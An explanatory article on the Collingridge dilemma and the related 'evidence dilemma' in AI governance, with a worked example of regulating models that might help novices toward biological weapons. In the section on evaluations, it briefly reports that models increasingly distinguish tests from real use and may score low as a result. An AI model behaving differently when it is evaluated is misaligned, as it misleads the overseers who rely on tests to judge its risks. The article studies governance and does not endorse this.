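# The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma in AI governance

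## The problem of when to regulate a new technology

The Collingridge dilemma is the problem of when to control a new technology. Governments and companies can act before they know what harm the technology does, or wait until they know and then find it hard to change. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have restated part of this problem as the "evidence dilemma". A choice that several AI companies faced in 2025 illustrates both dilemmas.

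Before a company releases a new AI model, testers check what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that can give expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. For several models released in 2025, the tests could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. This finding is weak because it leaves open whether an untrained person would get any further with the model than with a search engine, and Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

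Suppose a government regulator had to decide instead, with the same test results and no laboratory trial of novices. If the regulator restricts the model and it turns out to give no real help, biologists and students lose a useful tool without any safety benefit. The restriction may also outlive its purpose, because officials and firms will have built their routines around it. If the regulator doesn't restrict the model and the help turns out to be real, someone may use it in an attack before a trial reveals the danger. An unnecessary restriction is also hard to identify afterwards, because when no attack occurs, observers cannot easily tell whether the restriction prevented one.

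### The two dilemmas and their origins

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, formulated the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects on society to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge himself called this the "dilemma of control", and his examples, there and in later work, included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and large irrigation schemes. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he wanted people who were usually left out of decisions about technology to have more say in them.

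Authors who apply the dilemma to AI often mention it together with the "pacing problem", as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) does. The pacing problem is the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Solving it would not resolve the dilemma, because a parliament that could pass any law within a week would still not know which law to pass when a technology was new.

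The term "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report and describes a problem policymakers face. The abilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may therefore adopt useless or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's "State of the Science" statement (2023), the 29 countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support an international and independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The European Union also took part. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner,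 to chair the work. His mandate was to summarise the best existing research without producing new material, and to inform policy without recommending any.

The UK government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety when it presented the advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The project was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term home for the report.

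The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and the writing team kept full discretion over the content. The reviewers included AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This edition is narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One reason Bengio and colleagues give is that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

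### What the rules would apply to

General-purpose AI is the Safety Report's term for AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. The breadth of general-purpose AI makes early regulation harder. A drug regulator knows what a new drug is for, but the same language model can help one person revise for a chemistry exam and another make a poison.

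An AI system consists of one or more models, which are the trained programs at its core, and the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window and a filter that blocks certain requests. Many safeguards are in these other parts rather than in the models, so it matters a lot who runs the system.

Frontier AI is, roughly, general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable AI of the day. An unchanged model may therefore be at the frontier one year and ordinary two years later. A rule for "frontier" models will then no longer cover it unless the rule also sets a fixed level of ability.

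Developers release models in different ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, where the developer can watch for misuse, add a filter or withdraw the service. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it. This has real benefits for research and for people with few resources, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, but users can remove the safeguards more easily, they can work where nobody monitors them, and the developer cannot recall the model. (An open-source model goes further than an open-weight one: its developer also releases other essential components, such as code and training data, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share it.)

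Most of the early evidence about a model comes from evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model or system can do, how vulnerable it is and what effects it might have. They take place before or after release. One kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. In the pathogen case, it might show that a model answers virology questions as well as a specialist. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which would show whether its refusals hold up against a determined user. An uplift study compares how people perform a task with and without the model. Only uplift studies bear directly on the regulator's question, because a novice who gets correct answers from a model may still fail at the laboratory work.

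Even careful tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A high score may overstate how much a model would help a novice with no laboratory skills. A model may also score low because it has distinguished the test from real use, which models now do more often.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

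Decision theory uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it covers any chance of harm. The narrower use matters here because waiting for evidence has different effects on different kinds of incomplete knowledge. The distinction goes back to 1921, when the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* is still the usual starting point, for example in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*. Later authors added ignorance. The definitions in the table follow *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the examples apply them to the model that might help a novice.

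| Condition | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | How often a filter fails on requests drawn from a well-studied set |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Whether a novice with the model will succeed in making a pathogen |
| Ignorance | Only some known | Unknown | A harmful use of the model that no tester has thought of |

More research can make the second row more like the first. A good uplift study would put a figure, with a margin of error, on how much the model helps. The third row is harder, since nobody can design a study of an outcome that is not on the list. Andy Stirling, who co-wrote the article on Collingridge, sorts these conditions by how much people know about outcomes and likelihoods, and adds a fourth, ambiguity. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports his view that new knowledge often undermines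 what people thought they knew. A regulator who waits may therefore end up less sure than before.

Lawyers and ethicists attach different duties to cases where the probability of damage can be calculated and cases where it cannot. *The Idea of Precaution* explains that French and Italian writers use "prevention" for the first and reserve "precaution" for the second. The article examines the view that a duty to take precautions can exist even when people know only that the probability of damage is greater than zero.

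The philosopher Dominic Roser, whose argument *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises, disputes that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes a practical difference. He argues that policymakers almost always have probabilities, if only subjective ones, and should use them when nothing better is available. A regulator could follow him by asking specialists how likely they think it is that the model gives real help. Their answers would be numbers, but based on far less evidence than the failure rate of a filter.

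The Safety Report uses "risk" more loosely than Knight does, to mean the combination of a harm's probability and severity, even when nobody can state the probability. Many of its "emerging risks" are therefore uncertainties in Knight's strict sense, and some may border on ignorance.

### When, how strongly, and how reversibly

Discussions of the Collingridge dilemma usually treat it as a question of timing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, uses it to help decide when to act, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents it as the problem of regulating at the right time. But regulators who choose when to introduce a measure also choose how strong it is and how easily it can be reversed. These are separate decisions, but people often argue about all three at once when they debate "early" or "late"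 regulation.

Regulations adopted equally early can differ in strength. On the day the test results arrive, the regulator in the pathogen case could ask the company only to report them. It could also require a filter on certain biological questions, limit the full model to vetted researchers, or forbid the release altogether. Someone who wants regulation now and someone who objects that the evidence is too thin may find, when they discuss specific measures, that both would accept the reporting duty and that they disagree only about the ban.

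Collingridge used the word "corrigibility" for how easily people can discover and correct a mistaken decision (in AI research, it usually means an AI system's acceptance of correction). According to Genus and Stirling, he called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". In AI policy, people may later want to undo either a rule or the release of a model. A filter on a model that the company runs itself has a low control cost, because the company can loosen it if an uplift study finds no effect and tighten it if the study finds one. Publishing a model's weights cannot be fully undone. Laws fall in between. A parliament can repeal a statute, but firms will have invested in complying with it and an agency may depend on it for its budget, so even a weak rule can be harder to remove than its text suggests.

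Existing law shows that drafters can settle the timing, strength and reversibility of a measure separately. The 1992 Rio Declaration, one of the texts that David Gee collects in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, deals mainly with timing. Under it, where serious or irreversible harm threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation. The passage limits the strength of those measures only by requiring them to be cost-effective, and it does not mention reversing them. Under the European Union's 2002 food law, authorities may adopt provisional measures "pending further scientific information" when an assessment has identified a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health also lets members act provisionally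 when the evidence is insufficient. Both the food law and the WTO agreement let governments act early but require them to treat their measures as temporary.

The companies' decision in 2025 can be described in the same terms. They acted early, before anyone had shown that the models helped novices. The measure was moderate because they added safeguards but did not withhold the models. Whether it was reversible depends on how the models were released, because a company can adjust the safeguards on a service it runs but not on copies people have downloaded.

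Proposed responses to the two dilemmas differ mainly in whether they change a rule's strength, its timing, or how easily it can be reversed. Rules that only require developers to test and report are weak enough for a government to adopt early, and it can learn from the results. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to take a specified measure if a model shows a specified ability, which ties the timing of action to a test result instead of a date. Revisable rules make mistakes easier to undo. Societal resilience, such as stronger hospitals and better detection of outbreaks, fits this scheme less neatly because it leaves the rule unchanged and reduces the damage when the rule comes too late or fails.

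## Collingridge's argument and his own answer

Collingridge stated the dilemma of control on page 19 of *The Social Control of Technology* and gave much of the rest of the book to ways around it. He started from two conditions. People who want to avoid a technology's unwanted effects must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so that those effects do not occur. Often one condition or both are missing. The philosopher Marvin Croy notes that Collingridge called this a dilemma but never wrote it out as a formal argument, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, supplies two versions of his own. One that stays closer to Collingridge's wording has four premises and a conclusion:

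1. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology.
2. Early in a technology's life people can change it, but they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so.
3. Once the consequences are apparent, changing the technology is costly and slow.
4. Every attempt at control comes either early or late in this sense.
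5. Therefore attempts to control a technology are difficult, and often impossible.

Collingridge's conclusion is weaker than Croy's, which is that control is either impossible or not feasible. Collingridge wrote that control is "difficult, and not rarely impossible". He needed the weaker claim because his book gives advice on controlling technology, which would be useless if control always failed.

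He did not state the fourth premise, but the argument needs it, because without it a technology might pass through a middle period in which people know a fair amount about its effects and can still change it without too much difficulty or expense. Croy attacks the argument on this point. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They find three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power is that control comes from politicians and other outsiders, who regulate what researchers and firms have developed.

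The second premise contains both a factual claim and a standard of evidence. Collingridge wrote that people know too little early on "to warrant" control, and how much they need to know surely depends on how strong the control is.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life that followed. By the time he wrote, these effects were obvious, but the car was very hard to change. He called the first situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

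*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the argument mainly to studies of nuclear power and of the main sources of air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and to the history of the car. It also explains that more effort would not have removed the early ignorance, because a young technology is still changing and many of its effects do not exist until firms have deployed it at scale and people have adjusted their behaviour to it. In 1908, for example, mass commuting by car did not yet exist, so no study could have measured its effects on a city.

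### What makes a mature technology hard to change

Collingridge calls much of the difficulty "entrenchment". As a technology spreads, other technologies, firms and habits adjust to it, until changing it means changing them too. Replacing the petrol car, for example, also affects filling stations, refineries, repair shops, the government's income from fuel tax, and suburbs that people can reach only by road. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. The technology can still improve, as cars have become cleaner and safer, but only in the direction set by earlier choices.

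Vested interests also form around a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and enjoyed by particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. The people who would lose from a change therefore usually know who they are and can organise against it, while those who would gain, for example from cleaner air in twenty years, mostly do not think of themselves as a group.

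Collingridge identified three further obstacles, which Genus and Stirling find that later writers tend to pass over: competition, dogmatism and scale.

Collingridge thought that competition could discourage the search for alternatives, even though rivals have a reason to look for them. Once firms, states or regional blocs all expect the future to belong to one technology, they compete to build the best version of it and stop exploring others. A firm that paused to ask whether the technology was a good idea would fall behind those that did not. Fewer options remain, and influential people lose the habit of criticising them.

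Dogmatism protects a technology from criticism after people have invested in it. Collingridge blamed experts for much of this. He thought they were too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and that their work served the large organisations and governments that commissioned it. Institutions made this bias hard to detect. Some interests could pay for far more expertise than others, a few authorities could dominate a field (as one scientist did with environmental lead in the 1930s), and official secrecy kept important facts from critics. Collingridge saw nothing wrong with scientists openly arguing for a policy, provided that institutions expected experts to disagree, so his remedy did not depend on finding neutral experts.

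Scale differs from the other obstacles because a technology can have it from the start. An irrigation scheme, for example, can be hard to change in the week it opens, before any farmers depend on it. Collingridge's signs of scale were a long lead time, large units, a high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in the cases already mentioned and in the American space shuttle. Large units may be cheap to run relative to their output, but if the decision to build them was a mistake, people find out late and pay heavily to correct it.

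This also means people can recognise an inflexible technology early. Nobody needs to foresee the social effects of a dam to know that it will take ten years to build and that the concrete will have no other use. Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma relies heavily on this kind of information.

### The hedging circle

Planners can also help bring about the future they forecast. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle" and gave it a chapter of the book, with energy supply as his case.

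Suppose a region uses 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity at peak times, and its planners think demand could grow by 2 to 7 per cent a year. After ten years the region would need between about 1,220 and 1,970 MW. The planners regard a shortage as the serious error, because everyone notices a blackout, so they plan for 1,970 MW. They could instead pay people to insulate their houses, or encourage small local generators. But if those measures fell short there would be blackouts, so building more large power stations of the familiar kind looks safer.

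Ten years later the stations are running, and the utility has to pay for them whether or not anyone uses the power, so it sells electricity cheaply. Builders put electric heating into new houses, factory owners lose interest in saving energy, and demand reaches 1,800 MW. The planners conclude that their generous forecast was nearly right, and that stations for only 1,220 MW would have left the region 580 MW short. This comparison is wrong because households chose electric heating when power was plentiful, and would have wanted less electricity if fewer stations had been built. The planners nevertheless base their next forecast on demand of 1,800 MW and a decade of growth at 6 per cent a year.

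The circle depends on how planners count errors. They treat unmet demand as a failure but barely count surplus capacity, which goes unnoticed if demand rises to use it. The circle also depends on having only one kind of supply to expand. Genus and Stirling explain that the generous assumptions and the lack of variety reinforce each other, and that a decentralised system or an efficiency programme never gets a fair comparison.

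The American record is mixed on whether demand follows supply in this way. In the Pacific Northwest, demand for electricity had grown by 7 per cent a year for twenty years, nearly quadrupling. Forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that the trend would continue and predicted serious shortfalls by the 1980s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact on the grid* (2026), which calls their reasoning "not unsound". Washington State's public power agency began building five nuclear power stations, but the forecasts proved too high. InfrastructureNews reports that the bonds meant to finance the programme lost nearly 90 per cent of their value, and that the holders included ordinary people saving for retirement. Settlements took another decade. The planners had hedged much as Collingridge describes,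 but demand did not grow enough to make up for their overestimate.

The American energy institute RMI found a milder bias in the same direction. Over at least a decade, US planners overestimated demand by an average of one percentage point for each year of the forecast, so ten-year forecasts were more than 10 per cent too high. The errors did not cancel out across the system, which supports Collingridge's claim that planners forecast generously. The finding also suggests that demand does not reliably catch up, because the forecasts would have looked accurate if consumers had always used the extra supply.

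### Why he did not rely on better forecasts

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma had relied on better forecasting, and he expected them to fail. In a passage that Liebert and Schmidt quote, he wrote that "the future development of the technology cannot be foreseen in any detail" because it depends on many unknown factors. The hedging circle adds a further difficulty, since a forecast that influences what people build and buy may come true even if the forecaster understood nothing about demand.

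Collingridge's main target was Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total, or expected value. When evidence is thin, the planner uses subjective probabilities, much as Roser recommends for climate policy. Collingridge replied that decisions about new technologies are decisions under ignorance. The planner cannot list every outcome, and so cannot assign probabilities to the ones left out. A single expected value hides how much is missing. According to Genus and Stirling, the view that such methods are deeply misleading is central to Collingridge's work.

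This rested on a more general view that he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true. They can only try to refute it, and go on using it for as long as it survives. Collingridge had already extended this idea to values and decisions in his thesis at Aston, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979). Someone who tries to justify a decision has to appeal to a value, then to a more basic value that supports it, and so on. The chain can end only in a fundamental value that needs no support, and Collingridge argued that no such value exists. Most sets of value judgements also have factual consequences, so new facts can always count against them.

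He concluded that a rational decision is one that people have exposed to criticism, whether or not it is the best one available. Since any decision may turn out wrong, the thesis puts "a premium on decisions which may be reversed easily" and then develops measures of reversibility. The central idea of his answer to the dilemma is therefore slightly older than the book that made the dilemma famous.

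Collingridge contrasted this position with "justificationism", the belief that only a fully justified decision is rational. He thought this belief does practical damage. Officials who must prove that a reactor programme is right before starting it have a strong reason to play down their doubts. Once they have claimed proof, they have little reason to pay for monitoring that might show them wrong.

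The Popperian argument that any decision might be mistaken holds however good forecasts become. But it applies equally to buying a kettle and building a reactor, because it doesn't establish how likely a mistake is or how much harm it would do. Croy objects that without some idea of both, nobody can say how much is worth sacrificing to keep a decision reversible.

### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge proposed that people should choose between options by what would happen if each turned out to be a mistake. By his full definition, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can put it right quickly and at little expense. These parts can be added up:

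*cost of a mistake = cost of monitoring + (damage per year × years until people have found and remedied the mistake) + control cost*

The monitoring cost is what people spend on looking for mistakes, and the control cost is what they spend on fixing them. Spending more on monitoring shortens the time it takes to find a mistake. If a town tries out a new bus route with hired buses and counts the passengers every month, all these costs are small. If it digs a tunnel for an underground line, the control cost alone may be more than the town could ever spend on buses.

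His other terms describe ways of keeping this sum low. A technology is insensitive to error if people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and if choosing wrongly makes "little difference to the final pay-off". Flexibility means keeping several options available, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. To explain controllability, Collingridge imagined a controller steering a system through surroundings she cannot predict. She receives signals about how the system is behaving and can adjust it, but each adjustment takes time to work. The system is easy to control if she can respond to an error quickly and the system's performance drops little while she does so.

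Collingridge treated easy correction, easy control and open options as equivalent. Genus and Stirling distinguish the first two. Corrigibility concerns how easily people can correct a particular error, whereas controllability also covers whether society at large can redirect a technology, how much that would cost and how long it would take. An electricity company may be very good at repairing faults in its reactors while the public has no practical way to move investment away from reactors. The company's decisions about repairs are then corrigible, but the technology is not very controllable.

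People can choose this way without knowing a technology's consequences. Collingridge wrote that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", which requires no information about how the system will interact with its surroundings. A planner may have no idea what electricity demand will be in twenty years and still know which of two power stations takes longer to build. Collingridge thus accepted the dilemma's second premise, that people know too little at the start, but tried to make the third premise false by recommending technologies that stay easy to change.

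### One large power station or many small ones

Suppose a utility expects to need another 1,200 MW in ten years. It can build one large station at £1 million per MW, which takes ten years. Or it can order small units of 100 MW at £1.3 million per MW, each of which takes two years, and stop ordering if demand falls short. Because of the two-year delay, a utility that chooses small units will have ordered one too many if demand grows at half the expected rate, and two too many if demand does not grow at all. Assume also that a half-built large station is worthless, so the utility always finishes it. These figures are again invented.

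| Extra demand after ten years | Cost of one large station | Cost of small units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | £1,200 million | £1,560 million (12 units) |
| 600 MW | £1,200 million | £910 million (7 units) |
| None | £1,200 million | £260 million (2 units) |

If the forecast is right, the large station saves £360 million. If demand grows by only half as much, the small units save £290 million, and if it does not grow at all, they save £940 million. If the utility orders small units, it discovers its mistake within about two years and the remedy is to stop, so the control cost is close to zero. With the large station, years of construction pass before anyone can be sure how much demand there will be. Actual lead times can be longer than ten years. The most recent expansion of a nuclear power plant in the United States took nearly two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

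A Bayesian planner would ask for the probability of each row. If full growth and half growth were the only possibilities, the large station would have the lower expected cost whenever full growth was more than about 45 per cent likely (where £1,560 million × *p* + £910 million × (1 − *p*) equals £1,200 million). Collingridge would object that nobody has good grounds for choosing 40 per cent rather than 50, although the choice between the two options depends on it. He would also say that the table is incomplete because it has no row for a change in safety law, a collapse in the price of another fuel, or an event nobody has imagined.

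If all twelve small units have the same design and inspectors find a dangerous fault in it, the utility may still have to shut them all down together, as it would a single station. Using several different types would avoid this but cost even more, because the utility would need different spare parts and differently trained staff. Flexibility in Collingridge's sense therefore requires variety as well as small size.

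Following Collingridge's advice costs £360 million when the forecast turns out to be right, as the top row shows. This is the loss from forgone economies of scale, and he admitted that flexibility is generally expensive. In one passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge says that people usually pay for controllability with "high control costs", although elsewhere an easily controlled decision is one with a low control cost. The passage makes sense if it refers to what people pay in advance. Small units cost more to buy, but they let the utility recover cheaply from a mistake.

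Where the control cost cannot be estimated beforehand, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is then lost for good if the choice is a mistake. The utility cannot tell from any of this whether £360 million is a reasonable premium. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that taking his criteria seriously might end the development of new technologies altogether.

### Small steps and many critics

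Genus and Stirling show that much of this advice builds on the work of the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959), Lindblom recommended policies that depart only a little from existing ones, though many small changes may add up to a large one. He also wanted the people a policy was likely to affect to take part in making it. He called them "partisans" and thought their constant adjustments to one another prevented the worst mistakes of central planning.

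Small steps and wide participation support each other. A small step limits the damage a mistake can do, and the people who suffer the damage are often the first to notice it. For example, tenants in a new tower block know about damp walls long before the architect does. A council that has built only one block can listen to them and change the design of the next, but a council that has ordered fifty has a strong reason to dismiss their complaints. Collingridge drew on Popper for the reason to expect mistakes and on Lindblom for a political arrangement for finding them.

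Collingridge drew a strict rule from this, that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. He thought the change had to reach what he called the "normal machinery of politics", so a special committee or a new assessment method would not be enough. Public debate about a technology should also continue after its introduction, even if it sometimes leads people to reverse a deep commitment. Genus and Stirling suggest that his views imply governments should give less subsidy and fewer tax advantages to favoured technologies, and do more to keep alternatives viable.

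In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error needs interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes help to prevent mistakes by making it harder to start a large and inflexible project, but they could also make existing mistakes last longer. Once a technology exists, the firms that profit from it are among the interested groups, and they could use a veto to block its correction.

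### What later writers left out

Collingridge's name is now most familiar from work on responsible research and innovation, a movement in research policy that asks researchers and funders to think ahead about the effects of their work, discuss it with the public and change course in response. The movement is prominent in the European Union's Horizon 2020 funding programme. Writers in this field often cite the dilemma of control, but Genus and Stirling examined the literature and found that few of them engage with the rest of his thought.

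Writers in this field focus mostly on the prediction horn of the dilemma. They propose that scientists reflect earlier on the purposes of their research and that the public join the discussion "upstream", before the main choices have been made. Some argue that this can overcome the dilemma. Collingridge would probably have welcomed the discussion, especially if it produced more options, but he would not have expected it to reveal what a technology would do.

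When these writers do mention his answer, they often reduce it to watching for errors and keeping decisions corrigible. According to Genus and Stirling, he offered a longer list of strategies and treated them as equivalent. The list includes escaping the hedging circle, managing entrenchment, making experts less dogmatic and avoiding the drawbacks of large scale. Leaving out competition, dogmatism and scale makes the dilemma look like a badly timed shortage of information, when it is also about organisations that have the power to keep a technology going after others have seen what is wrong with it.

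Genus and Stirling also recover from Collingridge's work another way to hold innovators accountable. People can judge a project by qualities they can observe now, rather than by how convincing the innovator's predictions are. These qualities include whether the project is open to outsiders, proceeds in small steps, leaves alternatives available and can be reversed. People can ask the same questions about old technologies. Collingridge wanted scrutiny of an entrenched technology to continue for as long as people could still debate it, whereas much of the later work deals only with emerging technologies.

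Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people without power would get a hearing against those who have it. They also see a conflict between his preference for small steps and the urgent, large-scale change that problems such as climate change call for. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

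## Objections to the dilemma and the historical record

Critics have challenged Collingridge's premises one at a time, and the premise about early ignorance is the easiest to weaken. He wrote that people can identify a technology's harmful effects only after it has developed and spread. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Towards a prospective technology assessment*, call this "only partly true". They agree that nobody can predict what society will look like once a technology is in use, but argue that an outsider can examine the aims of researchers and their funders from the start.

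Their example is nuclear fusion. Much of the research implicitly assumes a plant of more than one gigawatt that feeds constant power into a centralised grid. No such plant exists, but it is already clear that one would be large and depend on special infrastructure. These are two of Collingridge's own signs of an inflexible technology.

Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, adds that many new technologies extend or combine older ones whose side effects are already known. A new type of fission reactor, for instance, raises familiar questions about waste and weapons material. Synthetic biology, the design of organisms for technical purposes, is a harder case. Schmidt sees the use of self-organisation as its central idea, so an assessor can tell early that the products might behave in ways their designers do not control. That is a reason for caution, but a regulator still would not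 know which harm to prevent, and Schmidt himself expects the risks to be hard to assess.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, makes the more concrete objection that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A factory that makes an unfamiliar product still burns fuel, uses materials and leaves waste, and analysts can estimate the effects without knowing how the product will change society. He finds that most of the major successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over the previous forty years involved harms of this kind.

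Collingridge, however, was writing about social consequences, which depend on uses that may have little to do with the original aims. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, gives the example of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which its designers meant for academic and military data. Studying their aims carefully would have revealed almost nothing about online fraud. Even the fusion example might justify funding smaller alternatives, but it would hardly justify banning fusion research.

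Social scientists have developed scenario methods for effects that cannot be foreseen from a technology's aims and materials. In constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, analysts write several stories about how firms, regulators and users might react to a technology and to one another. They discuss the stories with those groups while developers can still change the design. An insurer might say, for example, that she would not cover a new material without data on workers' exposure. The developer learns something useful from this without anyone having made a prediction. Anticipatory governance, which American researchers developed largely around nanotechnology, combines such foresight with public discussion and brings social scientists into laboratories. The responsible innovation movement has similar goals.

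These methods explore possibilities rather than forecast, so they reduce early ignorance without removing it. They are also hard to test, because if a developer changes course in response to a scenario, that scenario never comes true. Genus and Stirling report a more political complaint, that public discussions have remained marginal while the main commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. They also find that European research policymakers tend to start from an established line of innovation and then look for problems it might solve. Under those conditions, workshop participants can help improve a product but have little chance to recommend a different one.

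### Whether late control costs too much

Collingridge thought that control gets harder with time because firms and habits form around a technology. Parson describes ways in which time makes control easier. As an activity grows, the damage becomes harder to dismiss as trivial. Long arguments over whether a remedy is feasible also clarify the technical problems, and innovators demonstrate ways to solve them. People who want controls often lose the first round or two and win later.

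Parson, like Collingridge, uses cars as an example. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust, but governments did eventually control the pollution. Collingridge could answer that cities still depend on cars. Both can be right, because "control" can mean cleaning up exhaust or getting suburban residents to live without cars, and the first is much easier. Parson's account also assumes that the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible loss.

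Parson also disputes Collingridge's main case, nuclear power. Engineers can add several layers of protection to equipment, procedures and training, even though they cannot calculate every way a reactor might fail. Reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate puts later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. Parson draws the darkly comic conclusion that the country could replace its coal stations with Soviet reactors, suffer up to three Chernobyls a year and still save lives. The comparison depends heavily on the cancer estimate. With an earlier United Nations figure of 10,000 deaths, the limit would be one such accident a year.

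However, Collingridge opposed nuclear power largely because it was inflexible, and a good safety record doesn't make it more flexible. Washington State's bondholders lost their money even though there was no accident. Parson also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that there are no comparable safeguards for waste disposal or against the diversion of material for weapons.

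### Permissionless innovation

If late control often works, governments might do better to let people innovate first. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this default under the name "permissionless innovation". Under his approach, developers may try new products without prior approval unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He argues that courts, competition and informal standards deal with most problems as they appear, and that people adapt to the rest.

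The premise that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on helps Thierer's case, because regulators who cannot foresee them are likely to restrict the wrong thing. The harm from such a mistake is also easy to overlook, since people rarely complain about losing a product that was never allowed to exist. Thierer points to the commercial internet, which the United States let develop in the 1990s largely without requiring prior approval. He also complains, with some justification, that writers who use the dilemma to call for early control are often vague about what that control would be.

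Collingridge is closer to Thierer's position than his reputation suggests, since he too distrusted forecasts and wanted people to learn by trial and error. But Thierer expects markets, courts and people's ability to adapt to correct a mistake in most cases, while Collingridge thought correction would fail unless people had chosen a technology they could still change. Thierer does accept precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, but people may disagree about whether a new technology threatens such harm, and permissionless innovation offers no safe way to find out.

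### Whether technologies have an early and a late phase

Some critics reject the division into two phases. According to Genus and Stirling, Johnston (1984) and Kiran (2012) read Collingridge as an "externalist" who separates technology from society too sharply, as if engineers finished a device and society then reacted to it. In *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, Kiran (2012) examines telecare in the Netherlands, where technology is used to care for people at home from a distance, and argues that designers go wrong if they ignore how a technology gets its meaning and function in practice. A home blood-pressure monitor, for example, may reassure one patient and make another feel watched. Its effects and the chances to change it are still taking shape after it leaves the factory.

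Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive, but it accurately describes his account of entrenchment, which is about firms, institutions and habits. It is less accurate about his account of the early phase, where he wrote as if people in 1908 could simply have redesigned the car if they had known more.

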